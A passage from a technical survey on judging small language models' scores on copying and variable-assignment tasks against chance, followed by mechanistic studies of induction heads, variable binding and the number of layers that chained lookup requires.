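In the fully trained model, another head lowers the score of the repeated name. At the low point, that head directed less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention. Transplanting its mature weights into the early models recovered between 35% and 68% of the improvement from the rest of training, depending on the model's size. So the models learned to copy a name before they learned to suppress it, and for a while copying pushed their accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing.

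The dip also depends on the answer format. At the low point, the repeated name had an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and their average ranks among all possible tokens were about 15th and 29th. In free generation, the model would usually have written neither name. It would have scored close to zero, and nobody could have distinguished its preference for the repeated name from ignorance.

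A similar preference may explain an odd result on the primitives. In the 2026 paper by Kapl and colleagues, the smallest conventional model, a four-layer version of the 360-million-parameter design, averaged 14.0% over the five tasks, where guessing would average 16%. With 1,000 problems per task, bad luck would rarely lower the average that much. If the model guessed at 20% on the three variable-assignment tasks, its two copying scores must have averaged 5%. It would score 5% on copying if it chose a repeated word on half the problems and guessed uniformly on the others. The table gives only the average, so this is a conjecture. A bias in variable assignment could also have contributed.

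### Answer bias and competing wordings

Most biases are less damaging than a preference for repeated words. Suppose a model tends to choose 10 over 17 because 10 is more common in ordinary text. Since 10 is no more likely than 17 to be the right answer, a model with only this bias still scores 20%. Once the model has some ability, the bias can lower its score by outweighing a weak preference for the right number. It can then score near chance even though the prompt has moved its probabilities in the right direction.

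Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, propose a correction. They compare each candidate's probability after the full question with its probability in a neutral context from the same kind of task:

$$\text{corrected score}(c) = \ln \frac{P(c \mid \text{question})}{P(c \mid \text{neutral context})}$$

Suppose a model reads a problem whose answer is 17 and gives 10 a probability of 0.20 and 17 a probability of 0.15. By plain likelihood, 10 scores higher. If a prompt with no assignments gives 10 a probability of 0.10 and 17 a probability of 0.03, then the problem doubled the probability of 10 but raised that of 17 fivefold, so 17 has the higher corrected score. Holtzman and colleagues report consistent gains from this method without solved examples, on all the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models and a range of multiple-choice datasets.

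The paper is mainly about a different source of error, surface-form competition, which gives it its title. Several wordings of the same answer split the available probability. If "computer" is the listed option but the model also assigns high probability to "PC", that probability doesn't count toward "computer", and a worse option may score highest.

The reasoning primitives mostly avoid this problem, since the right answer is a word or number already in the prompt. On the math template, though, a model could answer "What is the numerical value of k?" with "k = 17" instead of "17". In multiple-choice scoring, this should lower the probabilities of all five numbers by about the same factor, without changing their order. In free generation, the longer answer counts as wrong unless the program extracts the number. Five solved examples should make the longer form rare.

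### The best of many prompts

The chance level rises when a researcher tries several prompts and reports the best result, because even if the model guesses every time, some prompts will score higher by luck. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for the social sciences, calls this the winner's curse and points out that it can occur without any training on the test data, because choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same examples is enough to cause it.

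Yauney and Mimno turn the problem into a stronger baseline. If a researcher reports the best of t prompts, they argue, it should be compared with the best of t random guessers. For a test with n problems, let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k of them right. All t guessers get at most k right with probability F(k)^t, so the expected accuracy of the best one is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} k\left[F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\right]$$

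With 100 yes-or-no questions and ten prompts, the baseline rises from 50% to 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, raising the baseline that far would take more than 10,000 prompts.

One study tested six compressed models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 16 tasks. In each of 288 experiments, it tried up to 200 different choices of solved examples and took the best result. That result beat ordinary chance in 255 experiments, but 56 of those (22%) did not beat a stronger baseline, the score expected from the luckiest of many guessers. The problem was smaller in published experiments with stronger models. Among results above ordinary chance, 3.3% and 6.0% failed to beat the stronger baseline in two sets with ten prompts each, and 9.8% failed in a set with 320 prompt formats.

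For the reasoning primitives, the correction is small if each score is based on 1,000 problems. The best of ten guessers at variable assignment would then average about 22%, compared with about 26% on a test of 100 problems. The same correction applies to picking the highest score from a table. The 2024 results contain twelve five-shot scores at chain depths 1 and 2, and the best of twelve guessers would also average about 22%. The conventional model's highest scores in that group, 21.9% and 21.6%, are therefore consistent with guessing. The MIDAS model's 26.5% and 28.3% at chain depth 1 are too high to explain as the best of twelve guessers.

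The formula assumes that the guessers are independent, but real prompts are not. Ten slightly different prompts may draw nearly the same answers from a model, leaving far fewer than ten chances to get lucky. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, allow for this in a related setting. They measured how much a new prompt improved on a starting prompt, using accuracy on whichever group of test examples fared worst. To estimate the gain from luck alone, they resampled the test examples 4,000 times, each time using the same sample for every prompt to preserve the similarities between prompts. They then subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its resampled gain and recorded the largest result for each sample.

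On a task of detecting toxic comments, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 expected from luck alone. On another task, the best gain exceeded what luck would produce. Marchenko and Somov also tested four prompts that had produced significant gains for the worst-off group on one model on two other models. None of the gains carried over, and some became losses. A prompt chosen for one model can therefore distort a comparison with another, even when its advantage on the first model is real.

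The usual remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of problems and report its score on another. This is unusually easy for induction copying and variable assignment, because researchers can generate as many new problems as they want.

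## Reading a score against chance

A model that guesses among five numbers will rarely score exactly 20%. It might get 18.9% on one set of problems and 21.3% on the next. A published score is evidence of ability only if it is further from the chance level than a guessing model's score would usually be.

### How far luck moves a score

Suppose a test has n separate problems and a model gets each one right with probability p. The standard error is the typical distance between the model's score on the test and p:

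$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error next to every score, along with the number of questions. About 95% of the time, a score falls within 1.96 standard errors of p, which gives these ranges for a guesser:

| Problems | SE at 10% | Usual range at 10% | SE at 20% | Usual range at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 4.1–15.9% | 4.0 points | 12.2–27.8% |
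| 1,000 | 0.95 points | 8.1–11.9% | 1.26 points | 17.5–22.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 9.4–10.6% | 0.4 points | 19.2–20.8% |

The calculations below assume 1,000 problems per task, since neither group states the number for its five-shot results.

Under that assumption, the five-shot results of Saunshi and colleagues (2024) fall into fairly clear groups. All the variable-assignment scores at chain depth 0 are far above 20%. For the other tasks, the table gives each score's distance from chance in standard errors.

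| Task | Chance | Conventional model | Distance | MIDAS model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, random letters | 10% | 14.9% | +5.2 | 24.3% | +15.1 |
| Copying, real words | 10% | 10.3% | +0.3 | 17.8% | +8.2 |
| Chain depth 1, basic | 20% | 21.9% | +1.5 | 20.6% | +0.5 |
| Chain depth 1, math | 20% | 19.2% | −0.6 | 26.5% | +5.1 |
| Chain depth 1, code | 20% | 21.6% | +1.3 | 28.3% | +6.6 |
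| Chain depth 2, basic | 20% | 17.7% | −1.8 | 18.9% | −0.9 |
| Chain depth 2, math | 20% | 18.8% | −0.9 | 20.4% | +0.3 |
| Chain depth 2, code | 20% | 19.0% | −0.8 | 19.5% | −0.4 |

At chain depth 1, only the MIDAS model beats guessing, and only on the math and code templates. At chain depth 2, no score is distinguishable from the 20% expected from guessing, though the conventional model's three scores average 18.5%, about two standard errors below that. The shortfall could be random variation, or the model may sometimes have answered with something other than one of the five numbers.

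The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the number of problems. If the test had only 100 problems per task, the MIDAS model's scores of 26.5% and 28.3% would be 1.6 and 2.1 standard errors above chance, which is weak evidence at best that the model does better than guessing.

A score far from chance rules out uniform guessing but doesn't show what the model did instead. All 22 copying scores that Kapl and colleagues reported in 2025 are at least three standard errors above 10%, but only seven are too high for a model that merely avoids repeated words to have reached by luck.

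A score near chance doesn't prove that a model is guessing. On a test of 1,000 variable assignment problems, a model with a true accuracy of 22% would score above 22.5% only about a third of the time, so the test would usually miss its ability. To detect a true accuracy of 21% four times out of five, a researcher would need about 12,700 problems, which is feasible here because a program generates them.

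The formula also assumes that the problems are independent. Miller gives the example of a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the simple one. The simple standard error could also be too small for the primitives if the same assignments appear in all three templates.

The standard error also leaves out variation in the model itself. In *Signal and Noise*, a 1-billion-parameter model's score on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of one training run, although the questions stayed the same. Training a model a second time can change its score by more than that.

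### Comparing two models on the same problems

A model that beats chance is not necessarily better than one that does not. In the 2025 results, the conventional 360-million-parameter model scored 20.5% on the basic template, and a variant called LN-Scaling, which scales down the inputs to later layers, scored 22.7%. Only the second score is outside the usual range for guessing, but the 2.2-point difference between the two has a standard error of about 1.8, so it could easily be luck.

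That calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate tests:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

If both models answered the same problems, a paired comparison is usually more sensitive. Problems that both models solve, or that both fail, contribute nothing to the difference between them. Let a be the number of problems that only model A solves and b the number that only model B solves. The difference in accuracy is (a − b)/n, and its standard error is

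$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

McNemar's test uses the same two counts. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which measures how well language models handle individual characters, applies McNemar's test to every pair of models and corrects for the number of pairs.

On the code template, the conventional 1.7-billion-parameter model of Kapl and colleagues scored 64.2% and the MIDAS model 61.5%. Both of these hypothetical breakdowns would produce those scores:

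| Only the conventional model right | Only the MIDAS model right | Difference | Standard error | Distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 247 | 220 | 2.7 points | 2.16 points | 1.25 SE |
| 89 | 62 | 2.7 points | 1.23 points | 2.20 SE |

The first is roughly what to expect if one model's success on a problem doesn't help predict the other's. In the second, the models mostly solve the same problems, which makes the same 2.7-point gap fairly good evidence of a real difference. The published percentages don't include the counts, so readers can't tell which is closer to the truth.

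Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Applied here as a rule of thumb, that standard error would be 1.5 points. The difference would then be 1.8 standard errors, so the conventional model's lead on this template is doubtful.

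Pairing helps less when both models are guessing. If their guesses are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points when both score 20%, and the scores must differ by about 3.5 points to suggest a real difference. If both models tend to answer with small numbers, for example, their answers will match more often, so the paired standard error will be smaller even if neither can do the task.

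Wang also separates two sources of noise. Data noise comes from which questions happen to be on the test, and prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points in an unpaired comparison for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers lowers it further, to between 2 and 4. Multiple-choice scoring picks the same answer every time, so repeating the primitives wouldn't reduce the noise, but adding problems would.

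The number of problems needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes 969 questions, and he suggests at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. His example assumes graded scores and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. With right-or-wrong scoring, averages near 20% and no correlation between the models, the same formula gives about 2,800 questions.

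### The chance-corrected score

Standard errors show whether a score differs from chance, but not how much of the task the model can do. The chance-corrected score puts guessing at 0 and perfect performance at 1:

$$\text{chance-corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

Suppose a model solves a fraction s of the problems and guesses uniformly on the rest, with chance level c. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)c, and solving for s gives the formula above. A score of 60% on variable assignment, where chance is 20%, therefore corresponds to solving half the problems, since guessing on the other half adds 10 points.

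The correction is standard practice when questions have different numbers of options. *None of the Others* (2025), a study of memorisation in multiple-choice tests, uses it, under the name Cohen's kappa, for subjects with three or four options. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on audiovisual art, applies it to each question before averaging.

The chance level is 16% for the five primitives that Kapl and colleagues averaged in 2025. The table shows how the correction changes the scores of their 1.7-billion-parameter conventional and LIDAS models.

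| Task | Chance | Conventional | LIDAS | Conventional, corrected | LIDAS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, random letters | 10% | 16.8% | 28.4% | 7.6% | 20.4% |
| Copying, real words | 10% | 23.6% | 31.0% | 15.1% | 23.3% |
| Variable assignment, basic | 20% | 20.8% | 36.7% | 1.0% | 20.9% |
| Variable assignment, code | 20% | 64.2% | 71.8% | 55.3% | 64.8% |
| Variable assignment, math | 20% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 36.0% | 61.0% |
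| Average accuracy | 16% | 34.84% | 47.34% | 22.4% | 37.3% |

The last row corrects the average for chance. Averaging the five corrected scores instead gives 23.0% for the conventional model and 38.1% for the LIDAS model. The two methods give different results because the two copying tasks have a different chance level from the other three. Either correction makes the LIDAS model's relative lead look larger. Its average is 1.36 times the conventional model's before correction and 1.66 times after. The 12.5-point difference is too large to be luck in the choice of problems, since its unpaired standard error is about 0.9 points if the tasks are independent.

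The corrected scores depend on the chance level used. If both models avoid repeated words in copying, the appropriate chance level for the two copying tasks is 20%, and the level for the average also rises to 20%. The corrected averages then fall to 18.6% and 34.2%, and their ratio rises to 1.84. The ratio for the same two models is therefore 1.36, 1.66 or 1.84, depending on the score assumed for a model without the skill.

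One solution is to measure the chance level. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, 2025) trained ten very small models and used their average accuracy on each multiple-choice benchmark as the chance level. This would account for any shortcut that tiny models learn, but not for shortcuts that only larger models learn.

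Correcting a score for chance doesn't make it more precise. The formula divides by 0.8, so the standard error at 20% grows from 1.26 to 1.58 points, and the score stays the same number of standard errors from chance. Krajewski and colleagues found that scores near chance varied so much that they excluded any run less than 5 points above chance when fitting their curves. By that standard, the only usable 2024 scores at chain depths 1 and 2 are the MIDAS model's 26.5% and 28.3%.

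The corrected score also doesn't show whether a model solves some problems perfectly or only slightly favors the right answer on all of them. And it can be negative. A model that never picks the right number out of five gets −25%.

### What an average hides

In the 2024 results, the MIDAS model scored 92.8% (math) and 86.0% (code) at chain depth 0, and 26.5% and 28.3% at chain depth 1. These scores average 58.4%. A model that was perfect at chain depth 0 and guessed at chain depth 1 would average 60%. It would rank above the MIDAS model even though it couldn't follow a single link, and the MIDAS model apparently sometimes can.

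Chance correction doesn't solve this problem. It turns the two averages into 48% and 50%, in the same order. Correcting the four scores separately is much more informative. The MIDAS model then gets 91.0% and 82.5% at chain depth 0, but only 8.1% and 10.4% at chain depth 1.

Judging by those separate scores, the model's 26.5% accuracy at chain depth 1 is too low to be explained by occasional mistakes in each lookup adding up. If it succeeded on 91% of lookups and the two lookups were independent, it would complete both on about 83% of the math problems, and guessing on the rest would bring its accuracy to 86%. Something about the second lookup, or about the longer prompt, is much harder for the model than a single lookup in five lines.

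The five-task average has a similar problem. For the conventional 1.7-billion-parameter model, more than three quarters of the advantage over guessing comes from the code and math templates. On the basic template, its score is indistinguishable from guessing. The LIDAS model's lead over the conventional model is spread more widely across the tasks and is largest on the math template (20 points) and the basic template (15.9 points).

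An average can also hide changes over time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, points out that overall performance can look stagnant if a model gets worse on easy examples while improving on hard ones. On these tasks, a loss of 5 points at chain depth 0 would cancel a gain of 5 points at chain depth 1, although the gain would be the more interesting result.

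Adding more tasks to an average may not make it more reliable. *Signal and Noise* found that 16 subjects from the MMLU exam distinguished differences between models from noise better than the full set of 57. The primitives produce few enough scores that papers can print them all, as Saunshi et al. and Kapl et al. did.

### Why "twice the accuracy" can mean so many things

Doubling a score means something different at each distance from chance. These are three examples for variable assignment:

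| Accuracy | Ratio | Chance-corrected score | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 40% | 2 | 0% → 25% | undefined |
| 22% → 44% | 2 | 2.5% → 30% | 12 |
| 45% → 90% | 2 | 31.3% → 87.5% | 2.8 |

The corrected ratio is closer to what people usually mean by "twice as good", but it is very unstable near chance. With 1,000 problems, the 95% interval around a score of 22% runs from 19.4% to 24.6%, which becomes −0.7% to 5.7% after correction. The corrected score of the model that got 44% could therefore be about five times as high or more, with no upper limit because the interval includes zero.

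On the basic template in the 2025 results, the LIDAS model's accuracy is 1.8 times that of the conventional model, and its corrected score is 21 times as high. Neither ratio describes the results well. The conventional model shows no sign of being able to do the task in this form, while the LIDAS model solves the equivalent of a fifth of the problems. The difference of 15.9 points, with a standard error of about 2, is easier to interpret.

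### When accuracy stays flat but the model improves

Accuracy records only whether the right answer had the highest score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how multiple-choice scoring discards the other information in the model's probabilities. The calculation starts with the probability the model assigns to the right answer out of everything it could write. Dividing this by the total probability of all the options gives the right answer's share. Accuracy is 1 if that share is the largest and 0 if it is not.

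With five options, a model always answers correctly if the right answer has more than 50% of the probability, and always incorrectly if it has less than 20%. Between those values, the result depends on the share of the most likely wrong answer. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a four-way question whose right answer has a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the wrong answers split the remaining 0.6 evenly, but wrong if one of them gets all of it.

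In variable assignment, a model can make progress that its accuracy doesn't show. It may first learn that the answer should be a number from the current problem, without learning how to look up the right one. If the problem contains five numbers, the probability of the right one might then rise from 1% to 20%, but so would the probabilities of the other four, and accuracy would stay at chance.

A model may also begin to look up values while a bias hides the effect. For example, it might strongly prefer the first number in the prompt. The shares below are for problems whose right answer is one of the other four numbers.

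| Stage of training | Right answer | First number | Each of the other three | Accuracy on all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 32% | 17% | 20% |
| Middle | 26% | 29% | 15% | 20% |
| Late | 29% | 26% | 15% | 100% |

At first, the model is right only when the answer happens to be the first number, which is 20% of the time. Most of the learning takes place between the early and middle stages, while accuracy stays the same. A further 3 points then raise accuracy from 20% to 100%. Real problems differ in difficulty, so accuracy would rise more gradually, but the mechanism is the same.

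Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. The right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options correlated that strongly for only about 40%, and accuracy tracked compute even less closely. Averaging over many questions doesn't fully fix this, because a shift of probability between two wrong answers can change the result on one question without an opposite change on another to cancel it.

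Small models' results can predict how larger models will rank much better when the scores aren't pass-or-fail. *Signal and Noise* instead used the log probability of the right answer, adjusted for its length. On GSM8K, the pass-or-fail scores of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two 1-billion-parameter models would do better in 46% of cases, no better than a coin toss. The new measure raised this to 76.7%. *DataDecide* (2025), which compared 25 sets of training data, found that such measures made the ranking of larger models on several benchmarks more than 80% predictable from very small experiments.

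However, flat accuracy doesn't always hide steady progress. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic, on which scores jump suddenly even when the measure gives partial credit. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a finding by Du and colleagues that performance on certain tasks stays at chance under any measure until the pretraining loss falls below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that small models trained on addition fell into separate clusters depending on the random seed, even under a continuous measure of error.

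The scores of about 20% at chain depth 2 are therefore ambiguous. The 2024 models may have been unable to follow two links, or they may have shifted some probability towards the right number without making it the most likely answer. The right answer's average share of the probability would help to distinguish these cases, but Saunshi and colleagues published only accuracies for these tasks. If a model's probabilities are unrelated to which number is right, the expected average share is exactly 20%, whatever the model's biases. If the shares typically vary by 10 points from problem to problem, the standard error over 1,000 problems is only 0.3 points, so an average share of 21% would be detectably above chance.

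## Theory and purpose-trained models: how copying and chained lookup are computed

Accuracy alone doesn't show how a model finds its answers. Theorists have worked out how a Transformer could copy a word or follow a chain of variables. Other researchers have found similar methods inside trained networks, including small ones trained only on these tasks.

### Copying with an induction head

Copying takes two attention heads that work together. At every position in the text, an attention head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position i with the key at each position j up to i, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1:

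$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}$$

The head then averages the values with these weights and adds the result to the information already at position i. If one weight is close to 1, the head in effect copies information from that position.

Suppose the text is "goat tin rope lamp tin". The right continuation is rope, the word that followed tin the first time.

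| Position | Word | Stored predecessor | Does the predecessor match the current word, tin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goat | none | no |
| 2 | tin | goat | no |
| 3 | rope | tin | yes |
| 4 | lamp | rope | no |
| 5 | tin | lamp | no |

In an early layer, a previous-token head puts nearly all its attention weight on the previous position, so each position holds its own word and the word before it. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query from the current word, tin, and its keys from the stored previous words. Only the key at position 3 matches, so the head copies the word there, rope, and makes it more probable as the next word.

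This works for any words, including random strings, because it never uses their meaning. But it needs two layers. In a one-layer network, the key at position 3 depends only on the word "rope" and its position, so it can't match a query about "tin".

In the copying task of Saunshi and colleagues, an attention head must also carry either the last word of the stretch or the answer forward to the arrow.

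### How well the induction-head hypothesis has held up

When the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it there and raises that token's probability. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identified these heads by their behaviour on a repeated random sequence, and proposed that they might account for most in-context learning in models of every size.

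"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 Transformers during training and measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, this drop grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A drop of 0.4 makes the right token about 1.5 times as probable, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither this sudden growth nor induction heads.

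The timing could have been a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. They changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token, which performs the previous-token head's function without an extra layer. One-layer models then learned from context, and deeper models started to do so earlier. They also removed individual heads from small models and found that induction heads produced almost all in-context learning in those made only of attention layers. For large models they had only correlations, based on as few as 15 checkpoints.

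Later work supports the narrow claim that induction heads do the copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it tested, with scores between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from three pretrained models and tested the models on synthetic sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) again found that copying appears abruptly in training, along with one head that copies and one that attends to the previous token.

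The broad claim has held up less well. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tested few-shot accuracy on 19 language tasks while disabling different heads. Accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, which pass on a representation of the task shown in the solved examples, and few of these were also induction heads. The two kinds may still be related. Kapl and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on in-context learning, cite the finding that many function-vector heads first behave as induction heads. They also studied a model that was made deeper by duplicating layers, and traced most of its strong induction heads back to heads that were already induction heads in the shallow network and were copied along with their layers.

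Feed-forward layers matter too. In *Reading Without a Reader*, disabling the feed-forward block in the same layer as the strongest induction head did at least as much damage as disabling the head. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes the mechanism in larger networks as more complex than the two-head version.

To answer a five-shot copying prompt, a model probably uses function-vector heads to identify the kind of answer required from the examples and induction heads to find that answer. A low score could come from a failure of either kind of head.

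Having induction heads doesn't guarantee good copying, either, and counting them is a poor way to predict how well a model copies. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tested models with 1.7 billion parameters on a random sequence repeated once. At a length of 2,048 tokens, one ordinary model had a loss of 13.8, whereas guessing uniformly from its vocabulary would give 10.8. On a geometric average, the model therefore gave the right token about a twentieth of the probability that a uniform guess would, although the repeat lay within the length of text it had trained on. Models with a purpose-built copying component copied better, though they had only 4 induction heads at a length of 128, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models.

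### Finding the value of a variable

In k=21, an equals sign separates the value from the variable, so a plain induction head would return the equals sign. *Assign and Add* (2026) analyses a small Transformer that avoids this error. The model learned to look up two variables and add their values, much as in pre-school math. In the first layer, each number attends to its variable and stores it as a label, and the answer position collects the variables in the question. In the next layer, the answer position attends to the numbers with matching labels, and a feed-forward layer adds them. The lookup uses the same pair of heads as copying, except that the first head skips the equals sign.

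Pretrained models also seem to use more abstract labels. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts that placed two people in the capitals of two countries, for example Alice in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and asked where one of them lived. They propose that the model adds the same label, which they call a binding ID, to a person and that person's country. The label stands for "first pair" or "second pair" and doesn't depend on the names. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country with Bob's label. In variable assignment, r and 17 would share one label, and b and 4 another.

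To test this, they estimated the difference between the two markers in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model by averaging over many texts. They then used this difference to swap the markers while leaving the names and countries unchanged.

| Markers swapped | Accuracy on the first person | Accuracy on the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The people's | 0% | 1% |
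| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of markers made the model pair each person with the wrong country, and swapping both sets restored the original pairs. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the markers. The markers aren't simply positions in the text, because exchanging the position information of the two people, or of the two countries, changed little. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, but they also found a question-answering task on which a model used a different mechanism.

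Later studies have looked at what the markers contain. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises a common finding that they encode order, so that the second entity goes with the second attribute. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten tasks and found that order works well for items at the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where models also rely on the name of the paired item and on a direct pointer to the answer.

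If small models depend mostly on order, their accuracy on variable assignment should be lowest for variables in the middle of the prompt. This is untested because the published scores are not broken down by line, but it would be easy to check.

It is harder to say which heads perform the lookup. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) disabled eight "binding heads" in each of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. This reduced their ability to fill in variables in code far more than disabling eight random heads did. But *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared three models of about a billion parameters and found that they used different heads to recall which city went with which name. In one of them, a search for heads with the expected attention pattern found heads that made the model's answers worse. The expected pattern is therefore weak evidence that a head helps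 with the task until someone disables the head and measures the effect.

### A network that learned to follow chains

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a Transformer from scratch on a task very similar to variable assignment. Each program has 16 assignments, with letters as variables and single digits as values, and a final line that queries one variable. Each assignment has a 30% chance of using a digit and otherwise refers to an earlier variable, if there is one. Reaching the answer takes one to four lookups, corresponding to chain depths 0 to 3. The programs also contain irrelevant chains, some of which branch off the relevant one. The network had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and it trained on 450,000 programs.

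| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Answered with a digit, but with no system for choosing it |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Often gave the digit from the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, later over 99.9% | Followed the chain |

In the middle phase, the network was right more than half the time without following chains. Its shortcut worked because the first line always assigns a digit, since there is no earlier variable to refer to, and because the generator favours long chains, which tend to start near the top. When the answer was on the first line, the network got over 90% right. It also did better on long chains than on single lookups, whereas a model that follows links but makes occasional errors should do worse on long chains.

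A guesser that uses only the first two lines can apparently reach about 56% on this test, so this informed-guess level is a better baseline than the 10% expected from uniform guessing among ten digits. Correcting a score of 56% against the 10% baseline gives 51%, which makes the network look as if it solves half the problems.

The reasoning primitives block this particular shortcut, because every number in a prompt starts a chain of the same length.

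To find out how the trained network worked, Wu and colleagues made a second version of each program that differed only in the digit at the start of the relevant chain. They ran the network on both and transplanted pieces of its internal state from one run to the other. If the answer changed to the new digit, that piece must have been carrying the value. In a program with b=8, q=b and z=q, the 8 moves to the line q=b, then to z=q, then to the query. Most of this happens in layers 6 to 9, roughly one link after another. The network reuses one attention head for both the second and third links.

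The network still used the shortcut after training. When the answer was on the first line, its earliest layers sent the digit straight to the final position, and changing the information there changed the answer more than 80% of the time. So even a network with over 99.9% accuracy doesn't follow the chain on every problem.

### p-hop induction and the number of layers

How many layers does a chain of a given length require? Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied this with a task called p-hop induction. One hop is what an induction head does: go back to the most recent earlier occurrence of the current letter, then move one place to the right. The task is to make p hops from the end of the text and report the letter there. For a text v₁, …, vₙ,

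$$\text{find}_1(i) = \max\left(\{0\} \cup \{j \le i : v_{j-1} = v_i\}\right)$$

$$\text{find}_p(i) = \text{find}_1(\text{find}_{p-1}(i)) \quad \text{for } p \ge 2$$

The answer is the letter at position find_p(n). A result of 0 means that the chain has run out.

In the nine-letter sequence d b c d b c a b a, the final letter, a, previously occurs at position 7, so the first hop leads to the letter after that occurrence, the b at position 8. The next hops lead to the c at position 6, the d at position 4 and the b at position 2.

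Variable assignment has the same structure. Removing the equals signs from the statements u=8, g=u and s=g and then adding the query s gives "u 8 g u s g s". Three hops from the final s lead to g, then u, then 8. This problem has chain depth 2, and in general the number of hops, p, is the chain depth plus one.

The obvious method makes one hop per layer. Sanford and colleagues found a much faster one, based on the fact that a Transformer works on all positions at once:

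1. In layer 1, every position stores the letter before it.
2. In layer 2, every position finds its own one-hop destination, as an induction head does. In the example, position 9 now points to 8, 8 to 6, 6 to 4, and 4 to 2.
3. In layer 3, every position looks up the pointer stored at its destination and adopts it. Position 9 now points to 6, and 6 to 2, so each pointer covers two hops.
4. In layer 4, the same operation makes position 9 point to 2, four hops away.

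Each further layer doubles the distance. If p isn't a power of two, each position keeps a second pointer that makes only the jumps it needs, such as one hop plus four hops for p = 5. The total number of layers is

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 p \rfloor + 2$$

| Hops (p) | Chain depth | Layers in this construction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 16 | 15 | 6 |
| 32 | 31 | 7 |

The construction needs only one attention head per layer and a fixed width, with numerical precision that grows slowly with text length. But it assumes that each position can apply any function to the information it holds. A real network has to learn those functions and may need extra layers for them.

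Sanford and colleagues also argue that the number of layers can't grow much more slowly than log p, provided that the network is narrow compared with p, p grows as a power of the length of the text, and the "one-versus-two-cycle" conjecture is true. According to this conjecture, many computers with limited memory that exchange messages in rounds need a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2. Such computers can imitate each Transformer layer in a fixed number of rounds, so a shallow, narrow Transformer that solved p-hop would refute the conjecture. The result describes how the required number of layers grows with p and doesn't give an exact minimum for, say, p = 3.

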